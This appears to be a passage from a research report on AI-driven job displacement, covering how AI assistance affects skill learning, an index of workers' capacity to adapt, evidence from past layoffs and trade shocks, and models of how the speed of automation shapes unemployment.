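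*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect among American adults recruited online. In the second experiment, 585 people worked through fraction problems, about half of them with an AI assistant that knew the answers. The assistant then disappeared without warning for the last three problems. People who had been given the AI solved 71% of these, compared with 77% for those who had worked alone. Most of the AI users said they had used it mainly to get answers, and they did worst, at 65%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, though people had again chosen how to use the AI. Nobody's pay depended on getting the answers right, so the results apply more to a dull 15-minute task than to a course that someone's livelihood depends on.

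An earlier experiment by Liu and colleagues found a much wider gap, 57% compared with 74%. But it excluded anyone who couldn't solve a few of the early problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass that check with the AI's help. The second experiment tested everyone before they could use the AI, so its result is more reliable.

It can be hard for people to tell that they aren't learning. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles did better with AI than they later did without it, so their practice scores overstated their own ability. Shen and Tamkin describe similar research on consultants with no technical background, who could do data-science tasks with AI but not after they lost access to it. A displaced worker could finish a course that uses AI feeling competent, then discover at the first interview that they lack the skills.

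Workers probably don't need to be able to do routine steps unaided if AI will always be available, just as accountants aren't tested on long division. But somebody has to notice when the AI's answer is wrong, and the programmers who had used AI fell furthest behind the others on questions that tested this. A worker who can neither do a task nor check it also adds little to what the employer could get from the AI alone. It is much less clear how much checking employers will still pay for as the models improve.

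Rajpal (2026), in *Upskilling with Generative AI*, found that freelancers use generative AI to plan their learning and explore new subjects, but don't make it their main resource because its answers are inconsistent, often don't fit their situation and take time to check. Complete beginners have the most trouble checking answers because they don't yet know what a wrong one looks like.

### What students have learned with AI

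Trials with students have had more mixed results. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI, and then tested them all without it. In the July version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes report that AI raised scores by 0.27 standard deviations, enough to move an average student ahead of about 61% of those without AI. A gain remained a week later, though the October version describes it as smaller. The gain lasted among students who had used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them.

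*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) also found a benefit, with 165 pupils in British secondary schools. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to solve a new problem after a session with an AI tutor than after one with a human tutor. However, a human tutor checked every AI message before the pupil saw it, and a laid-off worker studying alone at home would not have that supervision.

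Programming students who used ChatGPT to complete tasks remembered much less of their code than students who worked without AI. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), a study of 55 students, the AI group finished one task in about half the time. Right afterwards, 48% of them could accurately recall a line from the code they had just submitted, compared with 85% of the other students. At a later test, 41% of the AI group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others.

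The good and bad results are mostly consistent if learning depends on whether the person or the AI does the thinking. Contractor and Reyes found that students with AI spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information, while Shen and Tamkin told their programmers to finish as fast as they could. Most jobs are more like Shen and Tamkin's study, because employers pay for finished work. AI could therefore help someone learn on a retraining course and still make it harder to pick up skills at work, where adults do most of their learning. None of these trials followed participants long enough to show whether they got a job.

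### What holds most people back

A rough calculation shows why a somewhat slower mind matters less than a shortage of time. Suppose a new occupation takes 1,000 hours to learn, and an older worker needs 20% longer, or 1,200 hours:

| | 35 hours a week | 5 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Learns in 1,000 hours | 29 weeks | 200 weeks |
| Learns in 1,200 hours | 34 weeks | 240 weeks |

Learning more slowly adds about five weeks to a full-time student's training. Studying only five hours a week, which is realistic for a parent with a job, adds more than three years. An older worker who can afford to study full time therefore finishes long before a younger one who can't. The injured Danish workers who took degrees had support that let them study full time, and most of them finished, although few people over 40 enrolled.

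Slower learning would matter more if AI kept changing the work. A worker can manage an extra 200 hours of retraining once, but having to retrain every three years would add those hours each time.

How quickly adults can learn a new skill depends partly on what they already know. On average across the OECD, 26% of adults score at the two lowest levels in literacy and 25% in numeracy. Many of them would struggle with a technical course, however much time they had, unless they improved their reading or maths first. People who already know a related field can skip much of the course. The claims clerk would learn medical billing faster than a 22-year-old who thinks more quickly but doesn't know how insurance works.

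New skills help displaced workers only if an employer will hire someone who has just learned them. Most occupations take practice as well as study, and beginners get that practice by being paid to do work they aren't yet good at. In the occupations most exposed to AI, American employers have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties, who are the usual beginners and often the cheapest. A 45-year-old who has just finished a course in one of those fields will compete with them for the remaining entry-level jobs.

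## Which workers have the means to adapt?

Displaced workers need time to search or retrain, money to live on in the meantime, and nearby employers who can use their skills. In the United States, people in jobs highly exposed to AI tend to have more savings than other workers and live in places with more jobs, so they should find it easier to get through unemployment. But their skills are only slightly easier to use in other occupations, and they are slightly older on average.

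### How the adaptive capacity index works

Adaptive capacity is a worker's ability to move into new work after losing a job without suffering too much in the process. Manning and Aguirre built an index of it for 356 occupations, which employ 95.9% of American workers. The index averages four scores:

- **Savings:** the median wealth of people in the occupation, leaving out homes, businesses and vehicles and subtracting unsecured debt. The index uses the logarithm, so an extra $1,000 counts for more when people have little.
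- **Skill transferability:** how closely the occupation's skills match those used in other occupations.
- **Local job density:** the number of workers per square mile, in all occupations, in the areas where people in this occupation work. This is also a logarithm.
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

To measure transferability, Manning and Aguirre used a US government database that rates how important each skill and work activity is in each occupation. They calculated how similar each pair of occupations is, with 1 meaning that both need the same skills in the same proportions. They then averaged the similarities, giving more weight to occupations that employ many people or that the government expects to grow:

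Tᵢ = Σⱼ (Eⱼ × Sᵢⱼ × (1 + gⱼ)) ÷ Σⱼ (Eⱼ × (1 + gⱼ))

Tᵢ is the transferability of skills from occupation i. For each possible destination j, Eⱼ is the number of people employed there, Sᵢⱼ is its similarity to occupation i, and gⱼ is its projected growth from 2024 to 2034.

Suppose workers in a hypothetical occupation, records clerk, could move only into office work or care work. Office work employs 2 million people, has a similarity of 0.9 to the clerks' current work, and is likely to shrink by 10%. Care work employs 1 million, has a similarity of 0.5, and is likely to grow by 20%. Each field is weighted by its employment after that change, which is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 for office work and 1 × 1.2 = 1.2 for care work. The clerks' transferability is the weighted average of the two similarities, (1.8 × 0.9 + 1.2 × 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0.74. Most of that score comes from their similarity to other office workers.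 If AI can also do those office jobs, the formula accounts for that only to the extent that the growth projections do.

The four measures are in different units, so Manning and Aguirre convert each to a standard score by subtracting the average across workers and dividing by the standard deviation. With invented figures, the records clerks' scores might look like this:

| Component | Records clerks | Average | Standard deviation | Score |
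|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings (logarithm) | 7.6, or about $2,000 | 8.8 | 1.5 | −0.8 |
| Transferability | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.04 | −0.5 |
| Job density (logarithm) | 5.20 | 5.35 | 0.5 | −0.3 |
| Share aged 55 or over | 26% | 24% | 5 points | −0.4 (sign reversed) |

The clerks' average is −0.5. The last step turns this into a rank between 0 and 1. If 20% of workers are in occupations with a lower average, the clerks' adaptive capacity is 0.20.

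If the clerks' median savings were $40,000, their savings score would rise to +1.2 and their average score to zero. That would probably put them near the middle of the ranking, although they would be no better qualified for any other job.

### Who scores well and who scores badly

About 37.1 million Americans are in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI, according to *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). Of these, 26.5 million (71%) work in occupations with above-median capacity to adapt, and 6.1 million work in occupations in the lowest quarter for that capacity. Most of the 6.1 million do clerical or administrative work, and 86% are women. These workers make up a larger share of the workforce in college towns and state capitals, where universities and government offices employ many clerks.

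| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 1.00 | 111,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 0.99 | 341,000 |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 54% | 0.30 | 229,000 |
| Interpreters and translators | 82% | 0.29 | 53,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 0.22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 0.14 | 1.7 million |

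The secretaries in the table do not include legal, medical or executive secretaries. Insurance claims clerks and translators score slightly too high to be counted among the 6.1 million, but they are not well placed to adapt.

The 6.1 million figure depends heavily on how a few large occupations score. Office clerks, secretaries and medical secretaries account for about 5 million of it. If office clerks had scored 0.26 instead of 0.22, the total would have been 3.6 million. In another version of Manning and Aguirre's paper, which covers 300 occupations, the total is only 3.3 million. The more hopeful result barely changes, with 69% of highly exposed workers above the median instead of 71%.

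The link between exposure and adaptive capacity also seems robust. Manning and Aguirre found a correlation of 0.50 between them. *An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026), which rebuilt the index with public data on job density, found 0.47. The similar result confirms the calculation, but nobody has yet tested whether workers with high scores recover better after AI displaces them.

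### Why exposed workers look adaptable

Of the four components, savings (0.59) and job density (0.43) correlate most strongly with AI exposure. Skill transferability correlates more weakly (0.23). The share of workers aged 55 or over also correlates weakly with exposure (0.15), which slightly lowers exposed workers' scores.

The published correlations are enough to estimate the overall result with fewer components. The correlation between exposure and a sum of standard scores equals the sum of each score's correlation with exposure, divided by the standard deviation of the summed scores. For all four components, this gives (0.59 + 0.23 + 0.43 − 0.15) ÷ 2.19 = 0.50, which matches the published figure.

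| Components included | Correlation with AI exposure |
|---|---|
| All four | 0.50 |
| Transferability, density and age | 0.30 |
| Transferability and age | 0.06 |

Savings and location therefore account for almost all of the hopeful result. Judged only by skills and age, workers in exposed occupations are about as adaptable as everyone else. How reassuring the index is depends on how much savings and a dense job market help someone who loses a job.

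Manning and Aguirre also give all four components equal weight for simplicity, and they acknowledge that some may matter more than others. In *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, a comment on an earlier draft, Papanikolaou (2025) argues that the weights should reflect evidence on how much each characteristic helps people withstand displacement.

### What savings can do

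*Moral Hazard vs. Liquidity and Optimal Unemployment Insurance* (Chetty, 2008) examines whether unemployment benefits prolong joblessness because they make work less rewarding or because they let people without savings search longer. Nearly half of Americans who lost their jobs had no liquid wealth at the time.

Chetty compared unemployed men in states and years with higher and lower unemployment benefits. Among the quarter with the least wealth, 68% were still unemployed after 15 weeks where benefits were high, compared with 55% where they were low. Among the wealthier half, the level of benefits made almost no difference. If benefits mainly reduced the reward for working, wealthier men should have stayed unemployed longer too.

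Severance pay provides another test, because workers keep it even if they find a job the next day. Chetty found that severance pay nearly halved the rate at which men with few assets found work early in their search, but had little or no effect on men with more assets. However, firms that pay severance may employ different kinds of people. The survey also had no data on assets, so Chetty predicted them from age, pay, education and marital status.

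Manning and colleagues write that Chetty's study shows people with more savings taking longer to find "better-matching jobs", but Chetty measured how long people searched, not how good their new jobs were. When he directly compared people with different amounts of savings, he found no robust link between savings and search length, perhaps because savers differ from other people in many ways.

There is little evidence that a longer job search leads to much better pay. Manning and Aguirre cite an Austrian study by Card, Chetty and Weber in which severance worth two months' pay lengthened people's searches without noticeably raising their later wages. In another Austrian study, nine more weeks of unemployment benefits raised wages by 0.5%, while a German study found that longer benefits lowered them. For someone whose pay has fallen from $50,000 to $42,500, a 0.5% gain is about $210 a year.

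Money may still help in other ways. Manning and Aguirre cite research in which workers who received lump sums after losing a job were more likely to find permanent work. In *Mitigating Mobility Frictions*, Bekhtiar and Winter-Ebmer (2026) found that cash can also help people reach jobs further away. Austrian workers used to receive two months' salary if they were laid off after at least three years in a job, and nothing if they had worked there for slightly less. Bekhtiar and Winter-Ebmer compared workers on either side of the three-year cutoff and found that the payment raised mobility by about 8 to 12%, on measures such as the distance to the next job. The effect was largest for low-paid and low-skilled workers and for people in areas of high unemployment.

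So savings should have a large weight in an index of who can pay the rent while out of work, but a smaller one in an index of who will recover their old salary. This matters especially for exposed workers, because savings are their biggest advantage.

Papanikolaou suggests also trying a version of the index that includes housing wealth, which is many families' main form of saving. But a laid-off worker may struggle to borrow against a house. Chetty found no systematic link between home equity and how strongly people responded to unemployment benefits, and people with mortgages responded more than those without. These findings support leaving homes out when measuring what people can live on during a job search.

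### Who lost most in Sweden

*The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2023) provides some of the best evidence on how much earnings losses vary. The study covers about 180,000 Swedish workers who had been in their jobs for at least three years when their workplaces closed between 1997 and 2014. It compares them with similar workers whose workplaces stayed open. On average, the displaced workers earned 24% less than the comparison group after one year and 8% less after ten.

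Athey and colleagues used a machine-learning method called a generalised random forest to find out which workers lost most. The method repeatedly splits workers into groups by characteristics such as age or local unemployment, choosing the splits that best separate large losses from small ones. They predicted each worker's loss using only data from closures at other workplaces, then checked the predictions against actual losses. The tenth of workers with the largest predicted losses lost 46% of their earnings in the first year, and the tenth with the smallest lost 5.9%. Over seven years, the worst-hit tenth lost about two years' pay and the least-hit tenth about four months'.

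Age and education were among the strongest predictors. Young workers with a degree lost less than 10%, while older workers who had not finished high school lost over 40%. But losses also varied widely within these groups. The hardest-hit quarter of 30-year-old graduates lost more than the least-hit quarter of 55-year-olds with only compulsory schooling. Among people who lost jobs in the same closure, average losses ranged from 12% in the best-placed tenth to 40% in the worst-placed tenth.

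Any index based on occupational averages hides differences between workers in the same occupation. Computer network architects score 0.99 on Manning and Aguirre's index, but Manning and colleagues point out that a 30-year-old in San Francisco with varied experience may be much better placed to adapt than a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small company in a smaller market.

Sweden also provides evidence that location matters. After allowing for differences between workers, Athey and colleagues found that the areas with the largest losses had about a seventh of the population density of those with the smallest. Unemployment was 10.4% in the first group and 6.3% in the second. Weak local job markets most hurt people whose age or education already made them vulnerable. Yet displacement had almost no effect on whether people moved to another area for work.

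Living in a densely populated area may help workers less when AI causes the job loss. Manning and Aguirre cite research by Bleakley and Lin showing that displaced workers in denser places are less likely to change occupation, probably because they can find another employer who wants the same skills. A laid-off accountant in Chicago has more accounting firms to apply to than one in a small town, but that helps less if they are all replacing accountants with AI. Chicago would still offer more jobs of other kinds.

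The Swedish results support including age and job density in the index, but Athey and colleagues couldn't test the savings component because they had no data on wealth. The results also suggest that the index omits an important factor, how routine a person's work is. The best simple rule for finding the people with the largest losses combined routineness with age. Manning and Aguirre tried versions of the index that included routineness and still found high exposure and low capacity concentrated among clerical workers.

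Savings may also matter more in the United States than in Sweden, where taxes and benefits offset about 71% of the earnings lost by the worst-hit tenth of workers in the first year.

### Older and younger workers

Older workers' main difficulty is getting hired again. Manning and Aguirre cite a study by Farber in which displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find work than those aged 35 to 44. They also cite a study by Couch and Placzek in which older workers' earnings losses were more than twice those of younger workers. Older people were also less likely to retrain, move or change occupation.

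The index measures age only by the share of workers aged 55 or over, so an occupation made up of 25-year-olds gets the same age score as one made up of 50-year-olds. The evidence on young workers is more mixed. Manning and Aguirre cite research in which young American men earned 18% less than expected just after displacement and 9% less five years later. They also cite a recent study by Bartal and colleagues, which found larger losses among the youngest and oldest workers than among those in between.

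Small losses can add up over a long career. Suppose a 60-year-old on $50,000 loses 40% of their pay for the five years before retirement, or $100,000 in total. A 25-year-old on the same salary who falls 9% behind loses $4,500 a year, which reaches $100,000 after about 22 years. The 60-year-old is much worse off now, and the 25-year-old may well catch up before the 22 years have passed. But a young person's future earnings are most of what they have, as Papanikolaou points out, so losing a job can cost them a lot too.

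### Specialists and newcomers

Papanikolaou's main objection is that workers can be exposed to AI without being displaced. He cites his research with Hampole and others on how AI's effects depend on which tasks it can do. If AI takes over a narrow set of tasks, such as an economist's expense reports, workers can spend more time on the rest of the job and may become more valuable. If it can do a moderate share of every task, employers need fewer people. Two occupations with the same average exposure can therefore have very different prospects, so some of the 6.1 million people in vulnerable occupations may never need to adapt, while some better-placed workers will.

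Highly paid specialists can score well on the index and still have a lot to lose, because the index doesn't measure how large a worker's pay cut is likely to be. Kogan and colleagues found that technology has tended to lower top earners' pay even in occupations where it raised demand, while new entrants earned more. Suppose an analyst earning $150,000 is laid off and can find only a job paying $105,000. Savings of $90,000 would cover the $45,000 annual loss for only two years if the analyst kept spending as before. The analyst would still be far better off than a clerk whose pay fell from $42,000 to $34,000. Which of them needs more help depends on whether one is concerned about lost earnings or hardship.

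It is also unclear whether education reduces the loss. Manning and Aguirre cite a study by Braga in which workers with a bachelor's degree lost 20% of their wages after displacement and high-school dropouts lost only 3%. Athey and colleagues found that less educated workers lost more in Sweden. The results may differ partly because Braga studied wages, which only people with a job have, whereas Athey and colleagues included people who earned nothing. Less educated workers' average wage loss can be small if those who would have lost the most don't find work.

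The index is least useful for people who have not yet started their careers, although the clearest signs of AI's effect on employment so far are among young workers. Web developers score 0.97 on it, partly because the typical developer has savings. A graduate who can't get a first job as a developer may have student debt instead of savings.

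## What changes when many workers must adapt at once?

Much of the advice that helps one displaced worker does so because few others follow it. A claims clerk who retrains as a medical assistant needs a place on a course, a clinic willing to take on a beginner, and a vacancy when she finishes. If 20,000 clerks in her state try to do the same in the same year, the courses fill up, clinics can choose the applicants who need the least training, and pay for medical assistants falls. So how fast AI removes jobs matters as well as how many it removes. So far AI has improved quickly while job losses have stayed small, and nobody knows how long this will last.

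American employers lay off millions of people every year without long queues for work, largely because workers can fill jobs that others have left, as when a waiter who loses one job takes another waiter's old one. But if AI takes over a clerk's work, no similar vacancy opens up for her, so another part of the economy has to create an extra job. A French trial of job-placement help found that competition for a fixed number of jobs is a problem even on a small scale.

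### A queue for new jobs

Suppose six million people lose their jobs to AI, and the rest of the economy can hire one million of them a year. If the losses are spread evenly over ten years, 600,000 people a year need new work and nobody has to wait. If the losses are spread evenly over three years, two million people a year need work but only one million find it. The number waiting peaks at three million at the end of year three and falls to zero at the end of year six. If people find work in the order they lost it, the average wait is 1.5 years, and the last person to lose a job waits three years.

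| Six million job losses spread over | New jobs a year | Longest queue | Queue clears | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 1 million | None | – | None |
| Three years | 1 million | 3 million | End of year 6 | 1.5 years |
| Three years | 1.5 million | 1.5 million | End of year 4 | 0.5 years |
| One year | 1 million | 5 million | End of year 6 | 2.5 years |

These workers are all equally skilled and try equally hard, so the differences in how long they wait come entirely from timing and the number of openings. At $50,000 a year each, an average wait of 1.5 years costs them $450 billion in pay. Creating 50% more jobs cuts the wait by two-thirds when the job losses are spread over three years, but makes no difference when they are spread over ten.

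The number of jobs and training places can grow as more workers seek them. Employers create more jobs when hiring gets cheaper, which happens only because pay falls. Colleges add places when more people want them, but a nursing school needs time to find teachers and hospital placements.

### When people stop waiting

Some people give up before they reach the front of the queue. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models an economy in which AI eventually does 35% of all work and already does a tenth of that share. The remaining job losses total 31.5% of the workforce whether adoption is slow or fast. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level on the slow path and 4.4 years on the fast path.

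The number of displaced workers who move into new work each year depends on how many are waiting:

M = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

U is the number of people waiting and Z is the most the system can handle in a year. ρ is the rate at which people would get through if there were no congestion. Levy Yeyati set it at 1.26 a year, based on WIOA training records, which means an average of about nine and a half months. In his main scenario, Z is 2.6% of the workforce a year. The formula then gives these results:

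| Share of workforce waiting | Share that gets through in a year | Average wait at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1 year |
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 2.6% | 3.8 years |

Doubling the queue from 5% to 10% hardly increases the number of people who get through, so each person waits nearly twice as long.

While they wait, workers occasionally get a chance to leave the labour force, for example by retiring or claiming disability benefits. They leave if doing so is worth more to them than staying. A longer queue makes staying less attractive, and so does falling pay in the jobs they hope to get. In the main version of the model, a 10% rise in the number of people doing those jobs lowers pay by about 6%.

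In Levy Yeyati's model, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good when job losses come slowly, and 26% do when the same losses come faster. With half the capacity, the figures are 24% and 45%. He chose the model's settings to match the 8%, which he took from a January 2024 survey of displaced Americans, so that figure is not a forecast. The model adds the rise from 8% to 26%.

Each layoff also makes other displaced workers wait longer. At the peak of the slow path, one more displaced worker costs the others in the queue the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, slightly more than the 1.22 years lost through that worker's own transition. An employer deciding when to automate has no reason to count the cost to these other workers. Doubling the system's capacity cuts that cost to 0.31 years.

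Faster adoption brings productivity gains sooner, which could make up for the harm. Levy Yeyati calculates that full adoption would have to raise labour productivity by at least 7.2% to justify the fast path, if the free time of people who leave work is given some value. If only market output counts, the threshold is 12.0%. In the OECD scenarios he uses for comparison, AI raises productivity by about 4% or 9%. The larger gain would meet the first threshold but not the second, and the smaller gain would meet neither.

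The biggest weakness of Levy Yeyati's model is that nobody has measured the system's capacity. He notes that 37,119 displaced workers received WIOA training in the 2024 programme year. In a workforce of about 150 million, his main scenario would have room for nearly four million people a year. WIOA alone could not come close to that, but most people change jobs without a public training course. The model also assumes that AI does not directly make workers more productive in the jobs people move into, so pay in those jobs eventually falls by about 22% even on the slow path. That estimate is too pessimistic if AI makes people richer and they spend more on care, travel and restaurants.

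### Why some transitions take a generation

How many workers the economy can absorb depends partly on whether their skills suit the jobs that are growing. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, compared two periods in the United States. One began in 1900, when electricity and assembly lines were raising demand for manufacturing workers. The other began in 1980, when computers and communications technology were raising demand for workers such as managers and scientists.

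They used census data on men aged 16 to 64 to see whether the occupations that gained most from each technology grew faster than others. After 1900, employment in manufacturing-intensive occupations rose quickly. After 1980, relative pay in ICT-intensive occupations jumped within ten years, but their relative employment did not rise until after 2000. The early jump in pay suggests that employers wanted more of these workers than they could find, since pay would have risen slowly if demand had grown slowly.

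Men over 30 moved into manufacturing work almost as readily as younger men did, but they did not move into ICT-intensive work, where younger workers accounted for nearly all the growth. Adão and colleagues think the explanation is skill specificity, or how different the skills in the growing occupations are from those used elsewhere. They scored occupations by how much manual, routine and cognitive work each involved, and found that the ICT-intensive ones were unusually different from the rest.

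In their model, each generation chooses its skills when it enters the labour market, and existing workers can move only if their skills are useful in the growing jobs. Otherwise, rising pay in those jobs attracts young people, and the transition takes as long as one generation takes to replace another. If existing workers can move more easily, to a degree that roughly matches the early manufacturing period, the welfare loss from a slow transition falls by about a third.

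There is less evidence for 1900 than for 1980. The census did not ask about income until 1940, and Adão and colleagues had to assume, for lack of early data, that occupations ranked much the same by type of task in both periods. But the distinction is still useful for AI. If demand grows for people who check insurance claims that AI has processed, experienced clerks could move quickly. If demand grows for electricians and nurses, most of the new recruits will probably be young, and a 50-year-old clerk may see plenty of vacancies that she can't fill.

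### Automation that outpaces savings

A slow move into new work is harder for someone who can't borrow. Suppose a displaced worker has no savings but expects to be earning $40,000 a year again in two years. She might give up $12,000 of that later income to have $10,000 now, but few banks will lend against a job she doesn't yet have. Her old employer can borrow at 4%, so it values $10,000 now at about $10,800 in two years. Delaying the automation of her job could therefore be worth more to her than it costs the firm, but she can't pay the firm to wait.

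Beraja and Zorzi (2024), in *Inefficient Automation*, show that firms in this position automate too fast, even from the viewpoint of a government that does not care about inequality, provided it cannot fully make up for workers' inability to borrow. They fitted a model to US data, including changes in occupational pay since 1980, and calculated how much a temporary tax on automation should slow it down. Under the best policy, automation takes 22 years to get halfway, instead of 16.

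The overall benefit is small, equivalent to a 0.20% rise in everyone's consumption. Workers whose jobs are automated gain 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%. Giving the displaced workers the same benefit through wage supplements would cost about $20,000 per worker. *Optimal Gradualism* (Lehr and Restrepo, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method. It finds that a temporary tax on new technology can be worthwhile even if the technology eventually makes everyone better off, and that the tax should be higher when the people disrupted by the technology have to cut their spending sharply.

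In Beraja and Zorzi's model, automation takes 16 years to get halfway, so many workers can change occupation before it has gone very far. If AI moves much faster, more people will live off their savings at the same time, and the harm from limits on borrowing could be larger than they estimate. Chetty found that nearly half of Americans who lost jobs had no liquid wealth, which suggests that many would run out quickly.

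### Layoffs that reduce other firms' sales

Displaced workers also spend less, which can hurt the firms that replaced them. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) ask why firms would keep automating if they could foresee this harm.

Suppose an industry has ten equal firms. A worker costs $50,000 a year and AI can do the job for $15,000, so replacing the worker saves a firm $35,000. The worker regains 30% of the lost pay through a new job or benefits, and so is left $35,000 worse off. The worker would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so the industry loses $17,500 in sales. The firm replacing the worker loses only a tenth of those sales, or $1,750, and its nine rivals lose the rest. The firm therefore goes ahead, and its rivals do the same. Once every firm has replaced one worker, each has lost $17,500 in sales.

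Each firm still comes out ahead on that first worker, but every further job is harder to automate than the last. Acting together, the firms would stop when the cost of fitting AI into the next job reached $17,500. Acting alone, each continues until it reaches $33,250, which in this model means automating 1.9 times as many jobs. The size of the excess depends heavily on how much of their lost income workers regain:

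| Share of lost income regained | Lost sales per worker replaced | Jobs automated, relative to the firms' joint best |
|---|---|---|
| None | $25,000 | 3.25 times |
| 30% | $17,500 | 1.9 times |
| 85% | $3,750 | 1.11 times |
| 100% | None | The same |
| 110% | −$2,500 (a gain) | 0.94 times |

If displaced workers end up better paid than before, firms automate too little, because each firm gets only a tenth of the workers' extra spending. Workers' income losses after past mass layoffs have usually been far smaller than 70%. In the table, when workers end up earning 15% less, firms automate 11% too much, which is too small an excess to call a trap. The problem becomes serious if so many people lose their jobs at once that they go without most of their former income for years.

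Some of the model's assumptions exaggerate the danger. In its basic version, owners spend none of their profits in the industry, but in reality some of the money would go on other goods or on new data centres, which also employ people. The model also assumes that the industry's total output does not fall, so lower spending reduces prices and each dollar buys more. When Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas vary the model, they find that falling wages or more spending by owners would shrink the problem, while AI that produces more than a human worker would make it worse. Their argument is theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that AI layoffs have reduced firms' sales in this way.

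### What happened after the China trade shock

The rise of Chinese imports after 2000 is one of the best-studied cases of many people in the same places losing similar jobs within a few years. Economists had expected workers to move to other industries and regions, which would have made the harm less concentrated. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) combined census and employment records to follow individual Americans from 2000 to 2019. It compared commuting zones (areas where people both live and work) that were more and less exposed to Chinese competition.

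By the end of the period, the exposed areas had gained more jobs in other work than they had lost in manufacturing. The new jobs were mostly in lower-paying services, including shops, hotels, schools and medical care. But on average, the people who had worked in manufacturing did not recover. They were more likely than similar workers elsewhere to end up without a job or in lower-paid work outside manufacturing. Those without a degree and those who had already earned little did worst.

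Autor and colleagues report that the recovery came almost entirely from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs. Former manufacturing workers contributed very little. People also did not leave for places with more work, and migration into and out of the exposed areas was still unusually low in 2019, according to the abstract of *Places versus People*.

After a mass layoff, the number of jobs in a town can recover while many of the laid-off workers remain out of work. In a hypothetical town of 10,000 adults, 7,000 have jobs until a factory lays off 1,000 of them. Over the next 15 years, services add 1,200 jobs, of which 300 go to former factory workers and 900 to newcomers. If nobody moves away or dies, the town then has 7,200 jobs, 200 more than before the layoff. But it also has 10,900 adults, so the share with a job has fallen from 70% to 66%, and 700 of the former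 factory workers are still out of work.

This is close to what Adão and colleagues found for ICT, where newcomers did most of the adjusting. It supports Levy Yeyati's model less clearly. Some manufacturing workers did stop working for good, but Autor and colleagues found that more often people stayed where they were and never fully made up their lost earnings. This also counts against the idea that displaced workers mainly need a loan until their pay recovers, because many would have had trouble repaying it.

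Local employment grew again despite the lost wages, which suggests that spending held up better than in the layoff model's harsher cases. Many of the new jobs seem to have served local families and retirees. Pensions probably helped sustain spending, since a retiree's income does not depend on the factory staying open.

The import shock is better evidence about who recovers than about whether faster change does more harm. It hit all the exposed areas over roughly the same years, so the study can't show what would have happened if the imports had arrived over 30 years. Comparing areas also misses effects on the whole country, such as cheaper goods.

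Job losses from AI may follow a different geographic pattern from those caused by imports. Many of the towns that imports hurt depended on factories, but accountants and programmers mostly live in big cities with many kinds of employer, which should make it easier for them to find other work nearby. Factory workers could in principle have moved to an area that imports had not affected. Moving may help accountants less, because an accounting firm in Denver can use the same AI as one in Atlanta.

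### How fast is AI moving?

The speed of AI has to be measured in at least three ways, because an AI model can learn a task years before most firms use it for that task, and a firm can use AI for years without laying anyone off.

AI's capabilities are changing fastest. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data for its November 2026 *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal, such as making a program pass a set of tests, while much office work is vaguer. The estimate also covers only one company. Still, it gives no reason to expect AI progress to slow down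 and let workers catch up.

Business adoption is further behind. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. In August 2025, Harvey (2025) reported in *Goldman Sachs* that 9.3% of US companies were using generative AI in production, according to a survey.

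If every business eventually uses AI, the share using it would take about four years to rise from 9.3% to 25% on Levy Yeyati's slow path and 14 months on his fast one. The reported share rose that much in about 16 months, which looks much more like the fast path. But the earlier figure may have used a narrower definition, so some of the increase may not be real growth. A business can also count as a user when a few employees draft letters with a chatbot, which doesn't mean AI is replacing them.

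AI is cutting jobs more slowly than on either of Levy Yeyati's paths. Goldman Sachs estimates that it is cutting 16,000 US jobs a month, or about 0.13% of the workforce a year. Levy Yeyati's slow path starts at 0.9% a year and peaks at 2.6%, while the fast one peaks at nearly 9%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no widespread displacement.

One reason for the lag is that firms have to reorganise before they can do without people, as AT&T did before it could replace its telephone operators. The delay gives workers time to adapt, but a firm that reorganises in 2029 instead of 2026 will have a much better AI model to do it with, and might cut more jobs at once. If many firms wait for the same recession to reorganise, many workers could still end up competing for new jobs at the same time, even after a slow start.

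### The case for gradual adjustment

In the August 2025 research that Harvey describes, Goldman Sachs economists Joseph Briggs and Sarah Dong estimate that AI could displace 6 to 7% of American workers but raise the unemployment rate by only about half a percentage point. They note that job losses from new technology have tended to affect unemployment for about two years.

These figures are compatible if the losses are spread out. If 6.5% of workers lose their jobs over ten years, or 0.65% a year, and each takes nine months to find work, about 0.5% of the workforce is unemployed because of AI at any time. If the same losses came over three years, about 1.6% would be unemployed, even if finding work still took only nine months. So the forecast depends on the losses coming slowly and on new jobs appearing about as fast as people need them.

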